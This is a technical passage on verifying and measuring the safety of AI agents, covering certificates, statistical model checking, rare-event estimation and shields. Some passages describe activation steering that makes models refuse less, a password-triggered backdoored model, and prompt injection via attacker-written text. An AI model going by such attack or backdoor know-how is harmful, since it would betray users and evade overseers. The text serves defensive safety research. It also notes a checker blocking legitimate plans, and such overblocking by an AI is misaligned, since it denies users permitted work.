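The real policy therefore loses data on at most 0.25% of runs, however full the disk is.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use interval MDPs for stochastic neural policies in environments with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Their method works as follows:

1. Cover the possible starting states with a shape, such as a rectangle or an octagon.
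2. Find the lowest and highest probability that the network gives each action anywhere in the shape. The program first finds the range of each logit with an optimisation solver, then converts these ranges into probabilities.
3. If a range is too wide, split the shape and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. Compute a shape that contains every state that each action can lead to, and continue from there for a fixed number of steps.
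5. Compute the highest probability of failure in the resulting interval MDP.

Bacci and Parker prove that this bound is never below the policy's true failure probability, but it is much too high in some of their results. "Coarse" and "fine" refer to how readily the program split the shapes and whether it also merged some of them to save time.

| Task | Steps | Shapes | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
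|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, coarse | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, fine | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

Using octagons proves that the bouncing-ball policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 in the row above comes entirely from the abstraction. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous.

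These were small problems. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each, and the environments were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policy. Even so, the longest horizon the program could check within three hours was typically 6 to 20 steps.

More recent work tries to learn the abstraction from experience, so nobody has to write down the environment's equations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. Researchers can already train a small model of an environment and measure how far its behaviour differs from the original, which allows approximate verification of a neural policy. But Delgrange writes that current error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. A policy that is still learning breaks these assumptions by reaching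 new parts of the environment. In one of Delgrange's examples, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that the learned model wrongly predicts to be safe, because the model's data included no forklift traffic there.

### A number that never rises on average

With the lock program, a falling number proved that something must happen. A similar argument limits the probability that something bad happens. We look for a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

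- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every state that isn't unsafe, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. For Policy 2 we can try V(W) = 0.00125, V(B) = V(D) = 0 and V(L) = 1. The first two conditions clearly hold. From B and D, the next value is always 0. From W, the expected next value is

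0.792 × 0 + 0.198 × 0.00125 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0012475

This is slightly below 0.00125, so the third condition holds too. The risk of data loss is therefore at most 0.00125.

Suppose the agent loses data within n steps with probability q. In those runs V ends at 1, and in all other runs it is at least 0, so its average after n steps is at least q. The average can't rise above its starting value, V(W), so q is at most V(W). This is true for every n, so the probability of ever losing data is also at most V(W).

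V can overestimate the probability. For example, V(W) = 0.01 also passes the check but proves a weaker bound. V(W) = 0.0012 fails, as it should, because it is below the true risk of about 0.001247.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises, and V is a supermartingale certificate. The earlier certificates for finite MDPs are similar, but they list a number for every state. With infinitely many states, we need a formula instead.

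Suppose a trading agent's coins follow the same random walk as our earlier to-do list, with one more coin with probability ¾ at each step, otherwise one fewer, and bankruptcy at zero. We can use V(n) = (⅓)ⁿ for an agent with n coins. V(0) is 1, and for every n above zero the expected next value is

¾ × (⅓)ⁿ⁺¹ + ¼ × (⅓)ⁿ⁻¹ = (¼ + ¾) × (⅓)ⁿ = (⅓)ⁿ

An agent that starts with ten coins therefore goes bankrupt with probability at most (⅓)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. This short calculation covers all the states and has no time limit, whereas Bacci and Parker's bounds covered at most 20 steps.

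In the repeating model, Policy 2 is certain to lose data eventually, so any certificate must have V(W) of at least 1 and can't give a useful bound. We can still bound the risk over n steps by letting V rise by a small amount c per step on average. The risk is then at most V(W) + c × n. If V is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere, c is 0.001, so the risk over 100 steps is at most 10%.

### Certificates for reaching a goal

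A policy that does nothing may have a perfect safety certificate. To rule it out, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require V to keep falling until the agent reaches its goal. Their certificates also use a different scale. To prove that the agent reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, V has to meet these conditions:

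- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε above zero, V falls by at least ε on average from every state outside the goal where it is at most 1/(1 − p).

For example, we can prove that Policy 2 finishes without a loss with probability at least 0.998. With p = 0.998, 1/(1 − p) is 500, and we can choose V(W) = 1, V(B) = 0.1, V(D) = 0 and V(L) = 501. From W, the expected next value is 0.0792 + 0.198 + 0.501 = 0.7782, so V falls by more than 0.2. From B it falls by 0.1, so all the conditions hold with ε = 0.1. The true probability is about 0.99875. If an agent waited in W forever, V would stay at 1 and the proof would fail.

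### Training a network to be the proof

For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable formula for V. Researchers therefore train a neural network to compute it, in a loop:

1. Train V on sample states until the conditions hold there.
2. Have a verifier search for any state where a condition fails.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training data and repeat. If it proves that there are none, V is a valid certificate.

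We don't have to trust the training, because a bad network fails the check in step 2. But if the loop never finds a certificate, we learn little about the policy. The policy may be unsafe, or the network may be too small or badly trained.

Žikelić and colleagues use a loop of this kind for systems with continuous states and random disturbances. They can check a given policy, repair one that fails, or train a policy and its certificate together. They assume that a small change in the state changes the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so a check that passes with some margin at the points of a fine grid also covers the points in between. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 1,000 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs a million points and a six-dimensional one needs 10¹⁸.

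The reported results cover three control tasks. The policies always choose the same action in a given state, and the randomness comes from the disturbances. Certifying a policy that samples its actions would require treating its random choices as part of the disturbance.

The largest comparison with established tools comes from hardware, where the state space is finite but can be enormous. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) train neural ranking functions to prove LTL properties of circuit designs, without any probabilities. They build an automaton that visits certain marked states infinitely often exactly when a run violates the property. The network's output must never rise, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. A violating run would therefore make the output fall infinitely often, which is impossible, so every run of the circuit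 satisfies the property.

A solver then checks a single step of the circuit for all possible register values, which is much easier than following whole runs. On 194 standard verification tasks, with any time limit below five hours, this method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial tool.

Progress on random systems has been mostly theoretical. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns certificates for systems that change continuously in time. If a certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least β in the unsafe states, the guaranteed probability of avoiding those states is 1 − 1/β, so a guarantee of 0.998 again needs a β of 500. The paper also reports that policies trained in the usual way often can't meet such a threshold, and developers then have to retrain them with little guidance on what to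 change.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) may offer a way to get certificates with less work. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives each state the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting less. Abate and colleagues prove that for suitable rewards, and under some conditions on how long the agent takes, we can turn this function into a certificate that the policy meets an LTL requirement with probability 1. The proof also covers stochastic policies.

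We can test the idea on Policy 1 by giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step in D and discounting rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The values are then 10 for D, 9 for B and about 7.9 for W, so their gaps from the maximum of 10 are 0, 1 and about 2.1. From W, the expected gap after one step is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.1, or about 1.22, which is below 2.1. From B, the gap falls from 1 to 0. This proves that Policy 1 almost surely finishes.

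So far, Abate and colleagues have tested this only on small finite grids, where they could compute the value function exactly. A network that only approximates the value function might fail the check even if the policy is fine. Other theoretical work includes *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), on a class of properties that contains all of LTL, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026), on MDPs whose probabilities depend on parameters.

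For a language-model agent, V would have to assign a number to every possible history, and the verifier would have to prove for all of them at once that V does not rise on average over the next tokens and the environment's responses. Delgrange observes that current methods of this sort need an accurate model of the environment, need differentiable equations, or don't scale to large problems. BEAVER avoids the difficulty by fixing the prompt and stopping after 32 tokens.

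## What can sampled runs establish?

To sample, we run the agent many times, count how often an outcome occurs, and use statistics to infer how likely it is. Unlike the methods of the last two sections, sampling needs neither a model of the environment nor access to the policy's action probabilities. The agent can be any size, as long as we can run it and recognise the outcome.

### What a clean record is worth

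A single log that ends in data loss proves EF L. But no number of clean runs proves AG ¬L, because the next run could contain the first loss. Runs alone can neither prove nor refute AG EF D, the claim that the agent can always still finish. To refute it, we would have to show that the agent has reached a state with no path to D. A thousand steps spent in L don't show this, since there might be an arrow out of L that the agent hasn't taken yet.

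With a softmax policy, we already know that almost everything is possible, so it is more useful to ask how likely a loss is. Policy 2 loses data on about 0.125% of runs. A team that tests it on 1,000 runs will see no loss at all with probability

(1 − 0.00125)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

A clean record does rule out high risks. An agent that loses data on 0.3% of runs gets through 1,000 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time, and a worse agent does so even less often. After 1,000 clean runs, the team can state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 0.3%. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n. The 95% means that at least 95% of teams following this procedure get a bound no lower than the true risk, not that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

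The company in our earlier example accepted a 1% chance of any loss over 1,000 tasks, which allows a risk of about 0.00001 per task. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that, it needs about 300,000 runs without a loss. If it had planned from the start to allow one loss, it would need about 474,000 runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Statistical model checking uses counts like these to decide whether a formula with a probability bound is true. In its simplest form, we choose a precision ε and an acceptable chance of error δ, and make at least

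n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed fraction then lies within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 18,445 runs. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so the number is the same for four states and for 10⁶⁰. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 11,500.

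*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of the count and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence. But a precision of 0.01 is too coarse for Policy 2, because it can't distinguish a risk of 0.00125 from zero. At a precision of 0.0001, Hoeffding's formula requires 184 million runs.

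If we only need to know whether the risk is below some threshold, a sequential test can need far fewer runs. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, who helped found the field in 2002, used such tests. To check P≤0.01(F L), for example, we can compare two hypotheses, a risk of 0.5% and a risk of 1.5%, and allow a 5% chance of error either way. Each clean run is slight evidence for the lower risk, and each loss is strong evidence for the higher one. The test ends when the total evidence for one side is strong enough. With no losses, it accepts the lower risk after 292 runs, and each loss adds about 109 to the number of runs required. About 70% of tests of Policy 2 would end after 292 runs, whereas an interval with ε = 0.005 would take about 73,800. However, if the true risk is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the test may give either answer.

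Language models make each run slow. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, using a well-known simulation of segregation in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. In one version, a single agent asked a small language model to classify its neighbours. Twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Each run needed 61 calls to the model, which took about 7.3 seconds each. The two versions behaved the same in every other measured respect. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take 95 days on the same machine, or half an hour without the language model. The runs are independent, so a team with enough machines could do them in parallel, but the total amount of computation would be the same.

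### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Blando and colleagues needed only 20 runs because their tool, MultiVeStA, stopped once its 95% interval was at most 0.1 wide. Hoeffding's formula would have required 738. The results varied little between runs, so the estimates may well be accurate. But Budde and colleagues class MultiVeStA's default stopping rule as unsound, meaning its 95% intervals can miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

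One cause is the textbook interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Its width is zero whenever all runs have the same outcome. If 1,000 runs of Policy 2 were all clean, which we have seen happens 29% of the time, the interval would contain only 0.

A second problem arises, even with the Clopper–Pearson interval, if we recompute the interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, so we are more likely to stop when the estimate is too extreme. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that set the number of runs automatically, and only two used a sound method by default. Both used Hoeffding's formula, which is safe but leads to more runs than necessary. A sound compromise is to use part of the allowed error for a rough first estimate, calculate from it how many runs are needed, and then make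 exactly that many.

The same mistake appears in methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities. These methods sample transitions, compute an interval for each probability, solve the resulting interval MDP, and sample again if the answer is too vague. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026), most published versions allow the full 5% error in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Allowing 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on would keep the total from exceeding 5%.

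Kueffner and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with 95% probability all the intervals are correct at once, so sampling can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best one. It requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

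### Open choices and nested formulas

We can sample a run only if every choice in it is settled. When a model leaves choices open, many tools silently pick among the available actions with equal probability, as D'Argenio and colleagues point out. For the unrestricted file model, such a tool would report a 5.6% risk of data loss. That is the risk under one arbitrary policy, and under other policies it ranges from 0 to 10%.

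D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies as well as runs. Their method represents each policy by a 32-bit number. When the simulation reaches a state with several actions, it combines this number with the state, hashes the result, and uses the hash to select an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so it defines a complete deterministic policy without a table.

The best policy found this way gives a lower bound on what is achievable, but sampling can't give an upper bound, since the search may have missed a better policy. If one combination of actions in 20 two-action states is much better than all the others, random sampling picks it about once in a million tries. Testing many policies also makes an error more likely. With 100 separate 95% intervals, the probability that at least one is wrong is up to 99.4%. To keep the total error probability at 5%, we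 can allow each interval only 0.05%, which raises the number of runs per policy from 18,445 to about 41,500.

A deployed agent's policy is fixed, but its users and attackers can still choose what to do. Simulating their choices at random would measure how the agent handles random users, which may be very different from how it handles a determined attacker.

Nested formulas also require many more runs. P≥0.99(G P≥0.9(F D)) required the agent to stay in states from which it has at least a 90% chance of finishing. To judge a single run, we have to test the inner formula at every state the run visits, and each test takes a new batch of runs from that state. If a run passes through ten states and each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%, assuming independent errors. The inner tests therefore need much lower error rates than the outer one. We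 also have to be able to restart the agent from any state. Copying a language model's conversation is easy, but restoring a database that the agent has changed may not be.

### Properties without a deadline

All the sample-size formulas assume that we can tell whether a run has the property. We can if the property has a deadline, as in F≤100 L, because we can stop the run after 100 steps. Without a deadline, a run that hasn't yet lost data may still do so later.

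Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. After a million tails, both answers remain possible. The same problem arises with the file agent when D leads back to W for the next batch. Policy 1 never loses data and Policy 2 is certain to lose some eventually, yet either could produce any finite record of clean batches.

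Finding a good policy is no easier. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy for an LTL formula in every environment from a limited number of samples only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is true. F goal (eventually reach the goal) and G safe (always stay safe) don't meet this condition.

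The argument uses two environments in which an agent can press one of two buttons, and usually nothing happens. In the first environment, each press of the left button leads to the goal with probability p, and each press of the right button leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can keep pressing the button that leads to the goal, so the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in either case. But until a press has an effect, the two environments look identical, so no learner can have a better than even chance of finding a near-optimal policy in both.

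The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one of the environments, the learner then fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed N is enough. Yang and colleagues then show that every LTL formula without a fixed horizon allows a pair of environments like these.

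A deadline removes the difficulty because rare transitions, which can determine the result over unlimited time, then have little effect. If a transition has probability one in a million at each step, ignoring it changes the result over 100 steps by at most 0.0001.

It also helps to know a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose that minimum is 0.001. If an action has been tried 3,000 times in some state and has never led to L, the chance of missing a possible transition to L was at most 5%. After enough tries of every action in each state, we know the graph of possible transitions with high confidence, and we can use it to work out what can happen in the long run. Budde and colleagues describe a related method for recognising that a run has entered a group of states it will never leave. The method has to store the states visited, which can take as much memory as the full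 model, and it uses up part of the allowed error.

In 32-bit arithmetic, a language model's smallest nonzero token probability can be as low as about 10⁻⁴⁵, which is useless in practice because nobody can take 10⁴⁵ samples. Tests of language-model agents therefore need a deadline, such as a maximum number of tokens or tool calls, and their results hold only up to that deadline.

### Making rare failures common

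Estimating Policy 2's risk of data loss to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 runs with ordinary sampling, almost none of which lose data. Importance sampling reduces this number by running an agent that loses data more often and correcting the estimate for the difference.

If the reckless agent deletes without a backup half the time, it loses data on 5.6% of runs, so 1,000 runs contain about 56 losses instead of the one or two expected under Policy 2. We weight each run that loses data by its probability under Policy 2 divided by its probability under the reckless agent. A run in which the agent deletes at once has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A run in which one backup fails before the agent deletes without one has weight (0.99/0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.04. Adding these weights and dividing by the total number of runs gives an estimate that is correct on average, and it needs about one-fortieth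 as many runs as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

The reckless agent must be able to fail in every way the original can. If it deletes rashly on its first attempt but never after a failed backup, the estimate approaches 0.001 instead of 0.00125, however many runs we make. If it deletes after a failed backup only very rarely, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high, because a few runs have very large importance weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and tries to reduce it by changing the model's parameters so that the ways of failing all become more likely by a similar factor.

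Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to harmful answers. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

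| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate is well below this, at least for those models' answers, but some of the rarest "failures" may still be the judge's mistakes.

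Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, so that it refuses less often. To keep the importance weights from growing too large, they also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

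Some of their estimates are much smaller, down to 5 × 10⁻¹². These are harder to trust because the comparison sample of 10,000 answers can't confirm a probability far below one in 10,000. Importance sampling also doesn't improve the 3/n bound in the worst case. If the altered model never produces some kind of failure, we can find that failure only by running the original model, and showing that its probability is at most 0.00001 still takes about 300,000 runs without it.

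The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Other recent methods avoid building an unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but devotes more computation to partial answers that look informative. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) moves step by step through complete texts, favouring those with the property of interest. Its experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model, so they provide little evidence about safety failures.

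### Random inputs to a deterministic model

Randomness can also come from the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study models that always choose the most likely token and estimate how often a random input leads to a particular one. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure these probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods they tested were limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

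Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token. A second approach, activation extrapolation, needs no such inputs. One version records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

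Importance sampling did better overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case in which it must fail. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, yet we can estimate the output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. A deceptive model that misbehaves only after seeing a secret password would be similarly hard to catch by searching for bad inputs.

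The ranking was less secure than it looked because it depended on adjusting each method's results using the known true probabilities. Wu and Hilton did this before scoring because many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule can't handle. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a rule that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

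Parulekar and Liu also tested a method called splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. An event with probability one in a billion might require passing nine levels, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous level has been reached. We can estimate each chance from a modest sample and multiply them. Their version works on internal activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It was generally the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted much more. A safety team might prefer the older method for that reason, but its tendency to underestimate less is an unplanned result of its bias and might not carry over to another model.

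All these tests used transformers with one, two or four layers and a single output token. The inputs were mostly random strings of tokens, unlike anything a user would type. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs and actions in the outside world.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A risk estimate for one query may not apply to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on the worst queries, which a small test set is likely to miss.

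Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set than the one they test. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, which gives about 10⁻²·⁷ for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, supports the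 assumption because it predicts this pattern for a broad class of distributions.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some were much further off, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

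In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to directly compute the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. This probability understates the risk, because a model could provide the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

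Angell and colleagues estimate risk by importance sampling, and their method can use a judgement of the whole answer in place of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. But the second set is only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split can put different wordings of the same request in both. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large, still far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. Their forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model.

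## What can be guaranteed without modelling the policy?

The methods in the last three sections all needed information about the policy, such as its action in every state, its token probabilities or thousands of sampled runs. We can also assume only that the agent may choose any action its interface allows at every step, and prove properties of the program and environment around it.

If AG ¬L holds with every action allowed, it holds for every policy, regardless of how the policy was trained or whether it samples or acts greedily. The proof also covers agents with unlimited notes, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether EF L holds for such agents.

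The file model doesn't satisfy AG ¬L because an agent in W can delete at once, so we have to change what surrounds the agent. Suppose a gate, a small program between the agent and the files, refuses any deletion until a backup exists. After a refusal the agent stays in W, so W now leads only to W and B. B leads only to D, so no path reaches L.

### Safety is easier to guarantee than success

| Formula | File model with the gate | What follows for an arbitrary policy |
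|---|---|---|
| AG ¬L | true | it never loses data |
| AF D | false | it may never finish |
| EF D | true | it may or may not be able to finish |

AF D fails even if backups always work, because an agent could ask to delete the files, be refused and ask again forever. Stopping every run after 50 steps would guarantee that the run ends, but not that it ends in D. Reaching D is guaranteed for every policy only if the interface leaves the agent no way to avoid it.

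EF D means that some path reaches D, but a particular policy may never take it. EF D is still worth checking because a gate that blocks every action also satisfies AG ¬L. If EF D were false, no policy could finish. A softmax policy gives every allowed action a nonzero probability, so it can finish whenever EF D holds, though the chance may be tiny.

The gate reduces the maximum probability of data loss over all policies from 0.1 to 0, but it also reduces the minimum probability of finishing from 0.9 to 0.

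In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building language-model agents. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action from a fixed list of four kinds. They proved that whatever it returns, the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only approved tools and stays within a step limit. The proof also covers random policies, because a run is a single sequence of actions once the random draws have happened, and the proof holds for every sequence.

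The result is stronger when the interface is narrower. If one permitted action is "run this shell command", the proof guarantees almost nothing about what the command does. The result also requires every effect the agent can have to pass through the verified interface. The rules can only concern actions and states, so Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness.

AgentVerify similarly treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine. Its LTL rules cover memory, tool calls, add-on skills and points where a human must be involved. Dantas and colleagues rate its evidence as having a high risk of bias, a category they use for early work with problems such as limited testing in a single domain.

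### Checking a plan before it runs

If the agent writes out a complete plan before acting, we can check the plan and still ignore how the language model produced it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, do this as an extension of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects agents from prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page. In CaMeL, one language model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL records where each value came from and checks each tool call just before it happens. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first call:

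1. It parses the program and creates a state for each point in it.
2. It replaces every "if" condition with a free choice between the branches, and every loop with a free choice between another round and leaving.
3. It labels the states with the tool called there, the tools called earlier, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A value computed from several others is only as trusted as the least trusted of them.
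4. It passes this model and a set of CTL formulas to the model checker nuXmv. If a formula fails, CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into feedback, and the first language model repairs the plan.

In one example, the plan reads messages from a chat channel, asks the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and writes to that address. The resulting model is a line of five states. The rule is

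AG(send message → recipient trusted)

It fails at the last of the three steps, because the address came from text that an attacker might have written.

Other rules concern the future, such as AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)), which requires that every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated. We can't prove this for an unrestricted agent, because it might create a ticket and stop. For a fixed plan, we can check whether every branch that creates a ticket later makes a call to resolve or escalate it.

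Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent in a computer security team, and for each rule a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They expected this difference because they had chosen rules that require more than checking single calls.

A second test used 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with no attacks. In 22 of them, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. They agreed on 59 of the other 75, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. All 17 blocked plans were for legitimate requests, though CaMeLoT's repair step, which was switched off, might have fixed some of them. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL can use facts that exist only at run time, such as who has access to a file.

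Like may transitions, the free choices in step 2 add paths that the program doesn't have, so a formula with A can fail on the model even though the program satisfies it. For example, a loop over five emails always ends, but the model contains a path that repeats the loop forever. An AF rule about a call after the loop would fail unless a fairness assumption excluded that path, and the published translation includes no such assumption. The safe plan for the security team contains no loop, so the problem didn't come up.

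EF formulas have the opposite weakness, because they can hold even when the behaviour they describe is impossible. For example, one user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. CaMeLoT turns this into AG(check transactions → EF change password), which holds if the code has a branch that changes the password, even if the condition for taking that branch can never be true. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples, but this formula has the AG EF form that we showed LTL cannot express.

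Tools are also black boxes in the model, so a proof of AF(isolate host) means that the plan always calls the isolation tool, not that the isolation works. The plan must be written in a restricted subset of Python and be complete before the agent starts. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents instead decide what to do as they see the results of earlier steps.

### Shields

We can restrict each of those agents' actions as it comes up. A shield computes the states from which the agent can stay safe and removes the actions that might take it outside them. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for conventional control systems in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018.

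For the file agent, the computation starts with the states other than L, which are W, B and D. It then removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set. W stays because backing up in W leads only to B or W. The algorithm for AG removed W because a single arrow to L was enough for removal. The shield then forbids each action that might leave the set, which here is only deleting in W.

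The computation also rules out actions that are safe by themselves but leave the agent with only unsafe options. Suppose that after filling the disk, the agent could only delete data without a backup. The full-disk state would then be removed from the set, so the shield would forbid filling the disk, even though that loses no data by itself.

Once the shield removes deletion in W, Policy 2 always backs up there and so becomes Policy 1. AG ¬L is true again, and so is AG EF D. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of a loss falls from 0.71 to 0. The shield uses only the model's arrows, not its probabilities.

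The current tool for building shields in environments with chance is TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, connected to the standard software for training agents. It computes a risk for every action in every state:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · P_min(s′)

P_min(s′) is the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s′. In W, deleting has risk 0.1, and backing up has risk 0 because a careful agent can avoid any loss afterwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If the environment contains opponents, the tool solves a stochastic game and assumes that they maximise the risk.

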